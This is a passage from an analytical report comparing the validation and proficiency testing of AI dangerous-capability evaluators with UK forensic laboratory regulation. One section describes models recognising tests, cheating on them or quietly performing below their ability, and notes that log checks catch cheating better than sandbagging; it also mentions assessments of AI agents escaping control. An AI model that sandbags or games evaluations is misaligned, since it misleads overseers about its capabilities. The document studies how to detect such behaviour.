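A separate review shows what such access can add. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR also read the private version. The public text put the speed-up in research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private text was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Someone with only the public text could not have seen how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks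 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

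Anthropic's reason is respectable, because a company worried about the pace of AI shouldn't give its rivals information that would speed them up. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. When a defence expert questioned a Randox drug test, the outcome of the case depended on anomalies in the laboratory's data, but an expert who doubted METR's estimate would find much of the relevant data missing.

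Redaction on this scale does not seem typical. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Evidence about how to speed up research may be more valuable to competitors than evidence about how well a company monitors its agents.

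The critic SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR was neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. SE Gyges thought the rules for accountants would probably have required METR to stand aside.

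METR's record partly answers the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026), which found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised, among other things, the small sample in a staff survey. Anthropic still gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, although it can require some redactions. The charge that Anthropic could revoke the arrangement is harder to answer. Good behaviour by both sides so far is evidence only about these two organisations, and another developer could offer worse terms to a more pliable evaluator.

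Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a different objection to private assessments. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature, and that standards will not develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect. The British government thinks the field is too immature for accreditation. If Cotra is right, redacted evidence could help keep it immature, as well as casting doubt on individual reports.

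### What an impartiality clause can do

Supporters of accreditation can respond to the worry about independence by pointing out that ISO/IEC 17025 already requires impartiality. A laboratory may not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work. It must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from ownership, contracts, shared resources and its staff's personal relationships, and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one.

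This would be useful for AI evaluators. An assessor could ask METR how it handles friendships with developers' staff, its shared building and its free tokens, and ask Accenture whether the people who evaluate a model are separate from those who sell services based on it. The answers would not have to meet the standard for accountants that SE Gyges had in mind, because the clause allows a laboratory to minimise a risk without eliminating it. But someone other than the evaluator would judge whether its precautions were adequate.

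The clause binds only the laboratory, though, so it can't oblige a client to supply an unreleased model, switch off the safeguards or hand over training records. If the client provides something unsuitable, the laboratory can turn down the work or state in its report that the results apply to the item as received. That caveat is usually enough for a blood sample, but for an AI model it may leave open the most important question, which is whether the version tested is the one the developer will release or use internally.

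The standard also does not require anyone to publish results. Its confidentiality section largely favours the client. Unless the law or the contract provides otherwise, the laboratory must keep what it learns about the client confidential and tell the client in advance what it intends to make public. This is sensible for a manufacturer testing a new alloy, but an AI developer could commission three accredited evaluations and publish only the most flattering, without any evaluator breaching the standard.

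Forensic regulation fills this gap with rules outside the standard, such as the duties to report serious failures and to let UKAS share its findings with the Regulator. Even then, the impartiality clause has not always stopped laboratories from giving in to commercial pressure, if staff at Randox did alter data to win police work.

Evaluators have begun to write their own terms. AEF-1, a standard from a group of independent evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR insists on disclosing redactions for a similar purpose. But these terms are voluntary, so a developer can look for an evaluator who doesn't insist on them.

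Accreditation might help here, in a way that has little to do with technical competence. An accreditation body could bar evaluators from signing contracts that let the developer edit their conclusions or hide the fact of a redaction, just as the Code adds its own requirements to the ISO standard for forensic laboratories. An evaluator could then refuse such a contract on the grounds that it would lose its accreditation by signing, and the developer would get the same refusal from every other accredited evaluator. The developer could still hire an unaccredited evaluator, or none at all, unless its customers or the law required an accredited one.

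## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations can be validated

An accreditation body can turn away an evaluator with good records but a weak test only if it can tell that the test is weak. Forensic laboratories must themselves supply the evidence needed to judge their methods, through method validation. Section 24 of the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* requires a laboratory to show that its method meets criteria based on users' needs, that it understands the method's limits, and that it reports results logically. If AI evaluators can't do the same, accreditation would show little more than that they keep good records.

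### From a question to a pass mark

Suppose a developer asks an outside evaluator whether its new model can take over a small company's network. No AI institute seems to have put a hacking test through the forensic procedure, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The evaluator starts with what the users of the result need. In forensics, the police order an examination but a court will rely on it, so the laboratory must consider the court's needs too. In AI evaluation, the developer orders the test, but ministers and network defenders may rely on it. A method is hard to validate when the users' needs are vague. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics*, a guide written before version 2 of the Code, gives the example of a search for images. A laboratory can easily test whether a method finds files with the JPEG extension. If the user asks for all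 photographs, including partly overwritten ones, the laboratory may need to do extensive testing and will probably still have to list the file types the method covers.

Under the Code, each requirement should be a single, testable statement in language that non-specialists understand. It should describe what the method will do, not how, and state whether that is essential or only desirable. The evaluator could write: "It is essential that the method detects any model that can take over a small, weakly defended company network without human help."

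A specification then makes the requirement measurable. The evaluator might define "can" as succeeding in at least 20% of attempts, with safeguards off, initial access to one machine and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The specification should also rule out uses the method does not support, such as judging a model's ability to attack well-defended networks. A quiz about hacking would not meet this specification. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that question-and-answer tests can reveal dangerous knowledge but may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills.

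The next step is a risk assessment. One approach the Regulator recommends is to go through each stage of the method, ask what could go wrong, and identify the check that would catch it. In digital forensics, the most common failure is probably missing data. Courts seldom comment on it, because a case may never reach them if nobody finds the evidence. Investigators may accept some missing data, but the Regulator warns that this data could have cleared the suspect. In the hacking test, the model might refuse to attack, a tool might crash, the tokens might run out, or the grader might not recognise an unusual route into the network. Reading the logs of failed attempts would reveal most of these problems, but not whether a better prompt would have led to success.

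The laboratory also reviews the requirements and the specification before testing. A reviewer here might object to the 20% threshold, since an attacker who can keep trying may be content with 5%.

The laboratory must set its acceptance criteria before the experiments begin. The Regulator advises against a criterion of 100%, except on data designed for the test, so the evaluator has to decide how often it can tolerate missing a capability. It could write: "When we evaluate models that have this capability, we wrongly report it as absent in no more than 5% of evaluations. The validation must show this with 95% confidence."

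The part of the miss rate due to chance is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed to cut that chance to 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. Ten would be too few here, because an evaluator would miss a model at the 20% threshold by chance in about one in nine evaluations. Fourteen attempts would just meet the criterion but leave almost no room for other kinds of error. With 30 attempts, chance would cause a miss in only about one in 800 evaluations.

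To show a miss rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to evaluate capable models 59 times without a miss, or 93 times with one miss. The evaluator can stop each evaluation at the first success, so a model at the threshold would need about five attempts on average, or roughly 300 across the 59 evaluations. The calculation assumes that the evaluations are independent. Fifty-nine evaluations that use the same five models and two networks provide weaker evidence than 59 unrelated ones. Statisticians can allow for such grouping with a technique called mixed models. NIST, the US standards agency, tried it on results from 22 AI models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely.

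Nobody has agreed on numbers like 20% and 5%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a zero for quantitative risk thresholds because it had none. A government or standards body could settle the matter by picking a number, much as legislators pick a speed limit, but testing the method against the criterion is harder.

### No answer key

The laboratory writes a test plan, and someone who did not develop the method should sign it off. The test material has to resemble real casework and include items likely to cause problems. Tully and colleagues quote a UKAS finding against a unit whose ten test handsets were not representative of the phones it examined. Covering every improbable case would take too long, so the laboratory has to judge how much variety is enough. It can at least check whether the method missed anything on a test handset, because the laboratory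 put the data there itself.

An AI evaluator can't load a known maximum capability onto a model in this way. For its 59 evaluations, it needs models whose best achievable success rate is at least 20%. It could use models that another team has already seen take over a similar network, and test whether its own staff can get them to do the same. That would measure how often the evaluator misses capabilities that somebody else has found, but it would leave out the capabilities that everybody has missed, which are the most likely to lead to the release of a dangerous model.

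There is no agreement on whether dangerous-capability evaluations can be validated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a model's performance depends so heavily on the test examples and prompts that it is difficult to show with high confidence that the model cannot do certain dangerous tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that efforts to improve benchmarks make average performance easier to measure, but that for frontier models it is more important to know the most a model can do.

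Forensic examiners face a milder version of the problem. They don't know what is on a suspect's phone either, and a method that recovers every message from a test handset may miss some on the suspect's. But two phones with the same operating system and app version usually store messages in much the same way. An evaluator has less reason to expect that the prompts and tools that produced one model's best performance will do the same for its successor.

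### Running, reporting and borrowing a validation

Once validation starts, the laboratory must not adjust the method to make it pass. If the method misses a criterion, the laboratory declares that the method has failed, and either abandons it or amends it and repeats some or all of the study. The laboratory should consider whether to use new test data for the repeat, because otherwise it may tune the method to the old data. An AI evaluator could easily make this mistake by improving its prompt after each failed attempt on the validation network.

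Someone who neither developed the method nor ran the validation then compares the results with the criteria. The laboratory writes a report detailed enough for competent outsiders to repeat the tests. It also writes a plain-language summary, no longer than two sides of A4, that includes the method's weaknesses. For the hacking test, the summary might read: "We detected the capability in all 59 evaluations of models that other teams had shown to have it. We do not know how often we would miss a capability that no team has found." A minister could understand this and would learn more from it than from a statement that the evaluator found no evidence of danger.

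Many laboratories adopt methods that someone else has validated. They may rely on the original data, but must first check that the tests were sound and suited to their purpose. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers validation* describes the next step as showing that the method "works in your hands", at every site and in every configuration the laboratory uses.

An evaluator that borrowed one of AISI's simulated networks would likewise have to show that the machines worked and that its own staff could get a familiar model to perform about as well as AISI had. It would also have to check the copy of the model it was testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies hosting the same model may set different limits on how much text it can handle, or run it at lower numerical precision, which can make it less capable.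 An evaluator that looked only at the average score might not notice these differences.

### Testing the tool instead of the method

Problems with validation made up 14% of the mandatory findings in UKAS's first assessments of digital forensics units, often because units had tested only their tools. The Regulator counts the examiner's actions, as well as all her tools, as part of the method. To copy a disk, for example, she uses a copying device, a write blocker to protect the original and a hash to check the copy. Each may work on its own, but she can still connect them wrongly, choose the wrong settings or ignore a warning. One unit had accepted misleading error messages in two tests of a program, although in a real case the same errors might have meant losing evidence.

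Marshall and Paige (2018), in *Requirements in digital forensics method definition*, traced part of the problem to the first step of validation. They examined a small random selection of procedures and validation records from two accredited laboratories. None of the procedures contained obvious technical requirements, and under most of them a process counted as successful if it finished without reporting an error. The validation plans listed the needs of the courts and the law, but no detailed technical requirements. The laboratories had mostly checked that a process gave the same result on different equipment, or the expected result in a particular test case.

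Toolmakers could not supply the missing requirements. Marshall and Paige sent toolmakers a questionnaire asking how they establish what their customers need, and received 14 replies, 12 of them from small providers. One replied, "I'm my own customer". Several better-known companies resisted the questions, and some said that even their general approach to development was commercially sensitive. Laboratories therefore usually had neither a list of their own requirements nor a toolmaker's list to compare it with.

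Without such a list, a test can pass for the wrong reasons. Marshall and Paige give the example of a calculator that always gives 5 for 2 + 2. A user who needs only 3 + 3 could validate it for that purpose, but would be unwise to use it for anything else. Such errors are hard to see in forensic software, because the examiner does not know beforehand what is on the device, and wrong output can look normal.

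Two laboratories are too few to show how common the problem was, though UKAS found similar faults in many units. Marshall and Paige also examined the public records of 100 accredited organisations outside forensics and medicine. Those organisations either stated the range and accuracy of their measurements in standard units or followed a published industry standard, so outsiders could see what they claimed they could do. Marshall and Paige thought digital forensics could do the same if technical working groups agreed on public requirements for common tasks such as copying a disk. They did not share Sommer's view that ISO/IEC 17025 was poorly suited to the field.

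AI evaluators could make the same mistake with a library such as Inspect Evals. An evaluator could show that the software starts the model, records its actions and correctly recognises a captured flag. Those tests would be worth doing, but they would not show that the evaluator had chosen a suitable network, given the model enough tokens or written a good prompt. Getting the same score as another team would not show this either, because both teams could have used the same weak prompt and got a score that was too low. Published requirements would help customers see when an evaluator had tested only the software.

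### What the AI institutes ask for

AI evaluators now have voluntary official guidance on some of the same topics. NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network completed its own guide, which builds on the draft, in July.

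For construct validity, the Network asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and explain why the chosen tasks are relevant. Irrelevant obstacles can easily spoil a test. For example, some web-browsing agents' test scores depend partly on how often they encounter a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that the NIST draft asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the capability itself or a proxy, and to avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

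An assessor could check that an evaluator has written all this down, but judging whether the reasoning is right would be harder. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and turned its recommendations into a checklist, but noted that concrete best practices for construct validity remain difficult to identify. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests of validity gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks for frontier AI. NIST still lists how to develop construct validity as an open question.

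The Network's guidance on elicitation is more concrete, and recommends dividing the test tasks into separate sets. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, refines its prompts and settings on about 70–80% of the tasks, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The Network calls failure to keep the final tasks separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The split has the same purpose as the Code's boundary between developing a method and validating it. It works well for a benchmark with 500 questions, but an evaluator with three simulated computer networks could hold back only one, and a result from a single network is a poor guide to results on others.

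When an AI model grades the answers, the Network wants evaluators to compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. This is ordinary validation, since people can usually agree on whether an answer met the written criteria. The Network also warns that evaluators who automate grading may come to favour tasks that a machine can score. They might, for example, test whether a model can capture flags rather than whether it can stay hidden in a computer network for a month, which is harder to score.

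The Network asks evaluators to keep records that would satisfy most forensic assessors: the full logs of the model and any AI grader, the exact versions of the model and test code, and every setting they tried, with the reasons for rejecting any. It also regards preregistration as best practice, with evaluators writing down and approving their experiments, and even drafting the report, before they start work on the model. Like the Code's acceptance criteria, preregistration makes it harder to decide afterwards what counts as a good result.

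Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models to argue that the draft should do more to encourage repeated runs. Of two models with the same average score, one may always fail on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. The researchers were mainly concerned about businesses that need reliable AI, but the distinction would also help evaluators looking for missed capabilities. If a model fails at random, more attempts may be enough to reveal the capability, but if it always fails at the same step, the evaluator should check whether a tool is broken.

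The Network's guide does not call for estimates of how often evaluators miss a capability. It also leaves open whether a reduced version of an evaluation, using less computing power, counts as good practice. An evaluator could therefore document a low token limit and still argue that it had followed the guide. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French institute INESIA on working with limited resources, which is to start with light testing and look for signs that deeper testing is worthwhile. This approach may be sensible for most purposes, but it would have failed on The Last Ones, which models could finish only with a high token limit.

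The guide's biggest limitation is that it covers only automated tests with ready-made questions. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of whether people can get round a model's safeguards, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. Many judgements about dangerous capabilities depend on these. AISI's simulated networks test agents, and an uplift study might be the best way to find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The guide also does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results.

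Some of this guidance exists elsewhere or is being prepared, but for now an assessor would have the most guidance for the evaluations that matter least to decisions about dangerous models. The NIST draft covers agents, though only in automated benchmarks, and the Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guides. In August NIST also released a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

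### Tests that models outgrow

A common objection is that AI improves too quickly for tests to be validated. If a laboratory needs months to validate a test, models may have outgrown it by then, as they quickly did with AISI's hardest network.

A validation remains correct however quickly AI progresses. A method that reliably detects models able to take over a weakly defended network will still do so when every new model can. But by then people will want to know other things, such as whether a model can defeat a professional security team, and the method can't show that. *Open-World Evaluations* notes that a test every model passes can still show how quickly or cheaply each one does it.

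New tests are harder to validate. Evaluators want a network that no current model can take over, so that the test can measure progress in later models. But this leaves them with no capable model on which to measure their miss rate. A human expert can take over the network to prove that a solution exists and the machines work, but this doesn't show that the evaluator can get an AI model to perform at its best. The evaluator can validate that part of the method only after some model has succeeded, when the most important result is already known.

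*Open-World Evaluations* points out that many validity problems appear only when a more capable model finds a shortcut that the designers did not foresee. Evaluators who change the benchmark to fix such a problem have to run the older models again, or they can no longer compare old and new scores. Under the Code, a laboratory may need a new validation study when deficiencies become apparent in a method already in use, which might happen to an AI evaluator every few months.

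It is less clear whether each new model should trigger revalidation. A laboratory that examines phones doesn't revalidate its method for every phone it receives, but it must respond when a new operating system stores data differently. Evaluators could follow the Regulator's approach to software updates, in which the laboratory assesses what has changed, tests the parts that the change could affect, and repeats the full validation only if the change is significant. They could decide in advance what counts as significant, such as a model that is still making progress when its tokens run out, or one that needs new tools.

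Elicitation is harder to fit into this scheme, because a good evaluator adapts its prompts and tools to each model. Under the Code, a validation is invalid if the laboratory amends its method while carrying it out. An assessor who applied that rule to individual prompts would favour evaluators who reuse old prompts over those who take the time to find better ones.

### Models that respond to the test

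Unlike phones, models sometimes recognise a test or exploit flaws in it, which weakens validation, and more runs can't fix this. The arithmetic for the 59 evaluations accounts only for random error. If a model performs worse whenever it recognises that a network is simulated, repeating the test will repeat the error. Validating the test on older models would not reveal the problem if those models had not recognised the simulation.

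Evaluators can still reduce the risk. The Network advises them to isolate the test environment, disable internet access where the test doesn't need it, and read the logs of failed or odd runs. They can also use another AI model to search the logs for cheating or for remarks about being tested, provided they check a sample of its findings against human labels. If a model mentions that it is being tested, they should report this and discuss how it affects the result. These checks work better against cheating, which usually leaves traces in the logs, than against a model that quietly does less than it could. Because of this second problem, the miss rate in a validation report would apply only to models that behave in the test as they would elsewhere.

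### Validating the procedure

Supporters of accreditation could reply that validation is meant to test a method, not to prove each result. A forensic laboratory validates its method, then relies on it for phones whose contents nobody knows. An AI evaluator could similarly treat its whole procedure for finding a good prompt as the method to be validated. The procedure would specify who works on elicitation, for how long, which tools they must try, when they raise the token limit and when they may stop. The prompt could then change with every model, and the validation would still hold.

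The Code already has a similar requirement for work that depends on judgement, such as comparing handwriting. The laboratory has to show that its practitioners give consistent and valid results, partly by having a second person examine the same item without knowing the first person's conclusion. An AI evaluator could have two of its teams test the same model separately. If only one team got the model to take over the network, the evaluator would know that its procedure can miss this capability. If neither did, both might have missed it for the same reason. The Code also calls for tests against material with known answers, which can reveal such shared errors, but AI evaluators have known answers only for capabilities that someone has already demonstrated.

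So this reply succeeds for most of the work. Evaluators can validate their grading, software, record-keeping and ability to reproduce known results, but they can't quantify the risk that a better team would have found more. The best available substitute is probably a rule for when to stop testing. For example, the rule might require the evaluator to keep raising the token limit until two increases in a row bring no improvement. An assessor could check that the evaluator had followed the rule, and it would have caught the company that never raised its limit, as long as the required increases were large enough.

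### Sharing the work

Small evaluators would not have the resources to validate everything themselves. Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty, and the Regulator has changed the Code to allow more centralised validation. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026) records that, as of February, laboratories adopting a method did not always end up with the same understanding of its limits, and that what the original testers learned could be lost. One member said that validation takes substantial effort, sometimes out of proportion to the risk. The Regulator's office said that its guidance on validation no longer fully matched the Code.

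A central body such as AISI could build simulated networks, confirm that they work, run several models on them and give evaluators the results. Each evaluator would then only have to reproduce some of those results with its own staff. This would remove much of the duplicated work, including finding bugs in the simulated machines. However, AISI could not publish the networks, because developers' training data might then include the solutions. It would have to decide which evaluators to trust and share the networks with them in confidence.

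Central validation helps least with elicitation, because a network is much easier to copy than a team's skill at getting a model to perform at its best. Central validation could also spread mistakes. If every evaluator used the same network and it had an undiscovered fault, they would all get the same wrong result, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A central body would need to keep looking for faults after releasing a network and tell every user when it found one.

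### Disclosing what is new

AI evaluators could follow forensic practice by using methods that are too new to be fully validated and disclosing that status. AISI could then report results from a test network it had only just built, without claiming to know how often the test misses a capability. A clean success by the model needs little validation, because it proves the capability whatever the evaluator's miss rate.

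The disclosure for a negative result would have to be specific enough to change how people use the result. A minister would learn very little from "This method is new." The evaluator could state how many attempts it made, what success rate those attempts could have missed, whether results were still improving at the token limit, and whether any model had ever completed the test. If ten attempts to take over a network all fail, and no model has ever taken it over, the table shows that a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about a third of the time, even with the best possible prompt.

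## Whether proficiency tests could show which evaluators are competent

A proficiency test assesses the organisation using a method, whereas validation assesses the method itself. A laboratory with inexperienced staff may do badly on a proficiency test even if its procedure is well validated, and one with untidy records may do well. Customers choosing between AI evaluators might also find a score easier to use than a validation report.

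### How the scoring works

ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests, and ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) covers the statistics. In a test for laboratories that measure alcohol in blood, for example, the organiser prepares one large batch of blood, divides it into vials and tests some of them to check that they are alike and that the alcohol level stays stable in the post. If the vials differed, a laboratory could get an odd result through no fault of its own.

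The organiser then sets two numbers. The assigned value is its best estimate of the right answer. The permitted standard deviation is the typical error it will accept from a competent laboratory. Each laboratory's score, called z, is its error divided by that allowance:

z = (reported value − assigned value) / permitted standard deviation

If the assigned value is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres and the permitted standard deviation is 4, a laboratory that reports 86 scores 1.5 and one that reports 70 scores −2.5. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, gives the usual interpretation, which is that a score of up to 2 in either direction is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more is unacceptable. If competent laboratories' errors follow a bell curve with the permitted standard deviation, about one laboratory in 22 will score beyond 2 by chance, but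 only one in 370 will score beyond 3.

*z-Scores and other scores in chemical proficiency testing* explains that the score is a laboratory's error divided by a permitted standard deviation, so the result depends heavily on how that deviation is set. The organiser can base it on how accurate users need the results to be, or on how much laboratories usually disagree. Basing it on usual disagreement gives a field in which everyone is careless a generous allowance, so nearly everyone passes.

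Another score, called Eₙ, divides the error by the combined uncertainty that the laboratory and the organiser claim for their figures. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. A laboratory that is only slightly wrong can still fail if it claims to be very precise.

### Speeds estimated from video

Police collision investigators and private experts estimate vehicles' speeds from CCTV and dashcam footage. They locate the vehicle in two frames, work out the real distance between the positions, and divide it by the time between the frames. A test organiser can know the right answer by having someone drive past a camera at a known speed. *ForeSpeed* (2025) describes a set of 322 videos made in this way with six cameras. Commercial software estimated the average speed reliably across various conditions, though the uncertainty grew when perspective strongly distorted the picture.

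In October 2023 Gary Pugh, then the Regulator, learned of unsatisfactory results in a proficiency test that FCIN, the police network for collision investigation, had run on this work. The Code, which requires such results to be reported, had come into force that month. A year later, in a speech published as the Forensic Science Regulator's *Conference 2024* (2025), Pugh described "significant errors made by many participants", limited validation and ineffective peer review. Neither the speech, his formal warning to the courts nor his annual reports give the errors in miles per hour, so a lawyer who reads them can't tell whether a typical participant was wrong by three miles per hour or thirty.

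Even a small error could matter, because experts may claim great precision. A template report from the Forensic Capability Network (FCN), which supports police forensic units, includes an example of a car travelling at 64 ± 0.65 mph over about 51.8 metres. At that speed the car covers the distance in 1.8 seconds, or about 45 frames of video at 25 frames a second. Misjudging the start or end by one frame would change the estimate by about 1.4 mph, more than twice the stated margin. If the car had really been doing 62 mph, the estimate would be only 3% too high. But if the test organiser knew the true speed almost exactly, the Eₙ score would be about 3, and the limit is 1.

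Pugh first had to find out who did this work. By April 2024 he had identified 37 police organisations and 11 companies, according to his annual report for 2023–24. Fifteen of the police organisations had suspended the work, while all the companies were still giving evidence. His final annual report also gave the total as 48.

In August 2024 the Forensic Science Regulator warned the courts, in *Regulator's notification 02-2024*, that no organisation met the Code's requirements for speed estimation. He pointed to weaknesses in how experts showed their competence, validated and chose their methods, checked their work and calculated uncertainty. An expert who gives no range for the speed, or a very narrow one, may not have calculated the uncertainty at all. A standard range used in every case may not suit a particular camera and road.

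Pugh also cautioned that a poor result in the proficiency test doesn't automatically mean that a laboratory's routine casework is poor, because organisers may include unusual features to test its checks. He had not yet determined whether there was a substantial risk in real cases. His caution is fair, but participants in a declared test have a reason to be more careful than usual, and many still made significant errors.

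The investigation led some organisations to train their staff, buy suitable software, document their methods and review old cases. Others stopped doing the work and passed it to organisations that carried on, which helps only if those organisations are better at it. In summer 2026, almost three years after the proficiency test exposed the problem, UKAS was still looking for organisations to help develop an accreditation process for speed estimation, according to its *Call for expression of Interest in the Accreditation of Testing*.

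Pugh wanted more proficiency testing after the failure at a drug-driving laboratory led to 1,778 prosecutions being rescinded. His review found that accreditation had not sufficiently exposed the risks there, and that it took a defence examination and an independent adviser to find the root cause. Laboratories that do drug-driving analysis then took a proficiency test, and a working group used the results to help write stricter rules. Pugh also promised to set up a permanent testing scheme.

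A government could likewise test AI evaluators before an accreditation scheme exists, and use the results to decide what the scheme should require.

### Learning from a shared exercise

A proficiency exercise does not have to rank its participants. Cell-site analysis uses phone-network records, sometimes with a survey of radio signals on the ground, to work out where a phone was. The Regulator commissioned an exercise for police forces and companies that do this work, so they could compare their performance with their own requirements and with each other's performance. According to the Forensic Science Regulator (2025), FCN emphasised reflective practice, so it called the exercise a "Collaborative Learning Exercise". It still assesses participants' proficiency. Taking part supports compliance with the Code, and the Regulator monitors participation.

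The gentler approach makes sense for a field that has only recently come under regulation. Since October 2025, cell-site experts have had to declare whether they comply with the Code. They had seen from the speed-estimation case that a poor test result could lead to an investigation and a public warning. An organisation that fears this has a reason to give the test to its best examiner and say little about what went wrong. But a learning exercise without published scores does not help a lawyer choose between experts.

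The government AI institutes have run their joint exercises in a similar way. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean teams traced the differences in their results by sharing code and logs. A later exercise by the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia revealed bugs in the simulated machines. The teams would have had less reason to show one another their mistakes in a graded competition.

These exercises have also shown that an organiser needs to check the test material before grading anyone on it. If a simulated machine breaks on some runs but not others, the evaluators are taking different tests, as laboratories would be if they received different blood samples.

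### Scoring an AI evaluator

Suppose an organiser gives several evaluators the same model and the same set of hacking exercises. It has established that the model can solve 60% of them, and it permits a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An evaluator that reports 57% gets an acceptable z-score of −0.6, while one that reports 44% gets an unacceptable −3.2. The second evaluator may have used a poor prompt, set the token limit too low or failed to notice a broken tool, and the organiser could read the evaluator's logs to find out.

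Luck also affects the score. If there are 100 exercises and the model has an independent 60% chance of solving each, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points, which is almost as large as the allowance. With 400 exercises, the standard deviation falls to about 2.4 points. The table shows approximately how often evaluators of different ability would score above 2 or below −2, based on a bell curve.

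| Score the evaluator would average over many tests | Chance of a warning or worse with 100 exercises | Chance with 400 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | Less than 0.1% |
| 55% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

A longer test is fairer to good evaluators and better at catching bad ones, but it also makes an evaluator that typically loses five points more likely to pass. If five points is too much to lose, the organiser must reduce the permitted standard deviation and then add still more exercises to keep the results from depending mainly on luck.

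When everyone uses the same exercises, chance would contribute at most 4.9 points. A model that always solves the same 60 exercises and always fails the other 40 would score 60% every time, so chance would contribute nothing. The organiser can run the model repeatedly to see how much its results vary. It can also ask evaluators to attempt each exercise several times and average the results, which is cheaper than building hundreds of new exercises.

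The z-score treats high and low results alike, which makes sense for blood alcohol but less so for a model's capabilities. If an evaluator reports 76% when the assigned value is 60%, its z-score of 3.2 is formally unacceptable. The model may have cheated, or the evaluator may have found a better way to use it than the organiser did. Someone has to read the logs to find out, and if the successes are genuine, the organiser should correct the assigned value.

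The 2024 exercise shows how hard it would be to choose the permitted standard deviation. The median of the three first results on the arithmetic problems was the UK's 94.8%. If that had been the assigned value and the permitted standard deviation had been 5 points, Singapore's 89.9% would have scored about −1 and passed despite the software problems. With a permitted standard deviation of 2 points, it would have scored about −2.5 and received a warning.

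But using 2 points would have earned both teams warnings on the reading-comprehension test, though neither had made a mistake. The American team measured 82.7 and the British team 73.3, so each was 4.7 points from the average of 78. The organiser could avoid this by telling everyone which prompt to use, but then the test would no longer measure elicitation, the skill customers most need to know about.

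### Where the right answer could come from

ISO 13528 describes five ways to set the assigned value. The organiser can prepare material with a known content, use a certified reference material, rely on one laboratory's measurement, take a consensus from expert laboratories, or take a consensus from the participants.

A consensus of participants is the easiest reference value to use when testing AI evaluators. NMI's *CPT statistical manual* (2019), from Australia's National Measurement Institute, lists it as a robust average, which limits the influence of unusual results. That works well if unusual results are usually mistakes. But suppose five evaluators use ordinary prompts and report that a model solves 39%, 40%, 41%, 42% and 43% of the exercises, while a sixth puts more work into its tools and gets 62%. The median is 41.5%. With a permitted standard deviation of 5 points, the best evaluator's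 result is 4.1 standard deviations above the median, so it fails and the other five pass.

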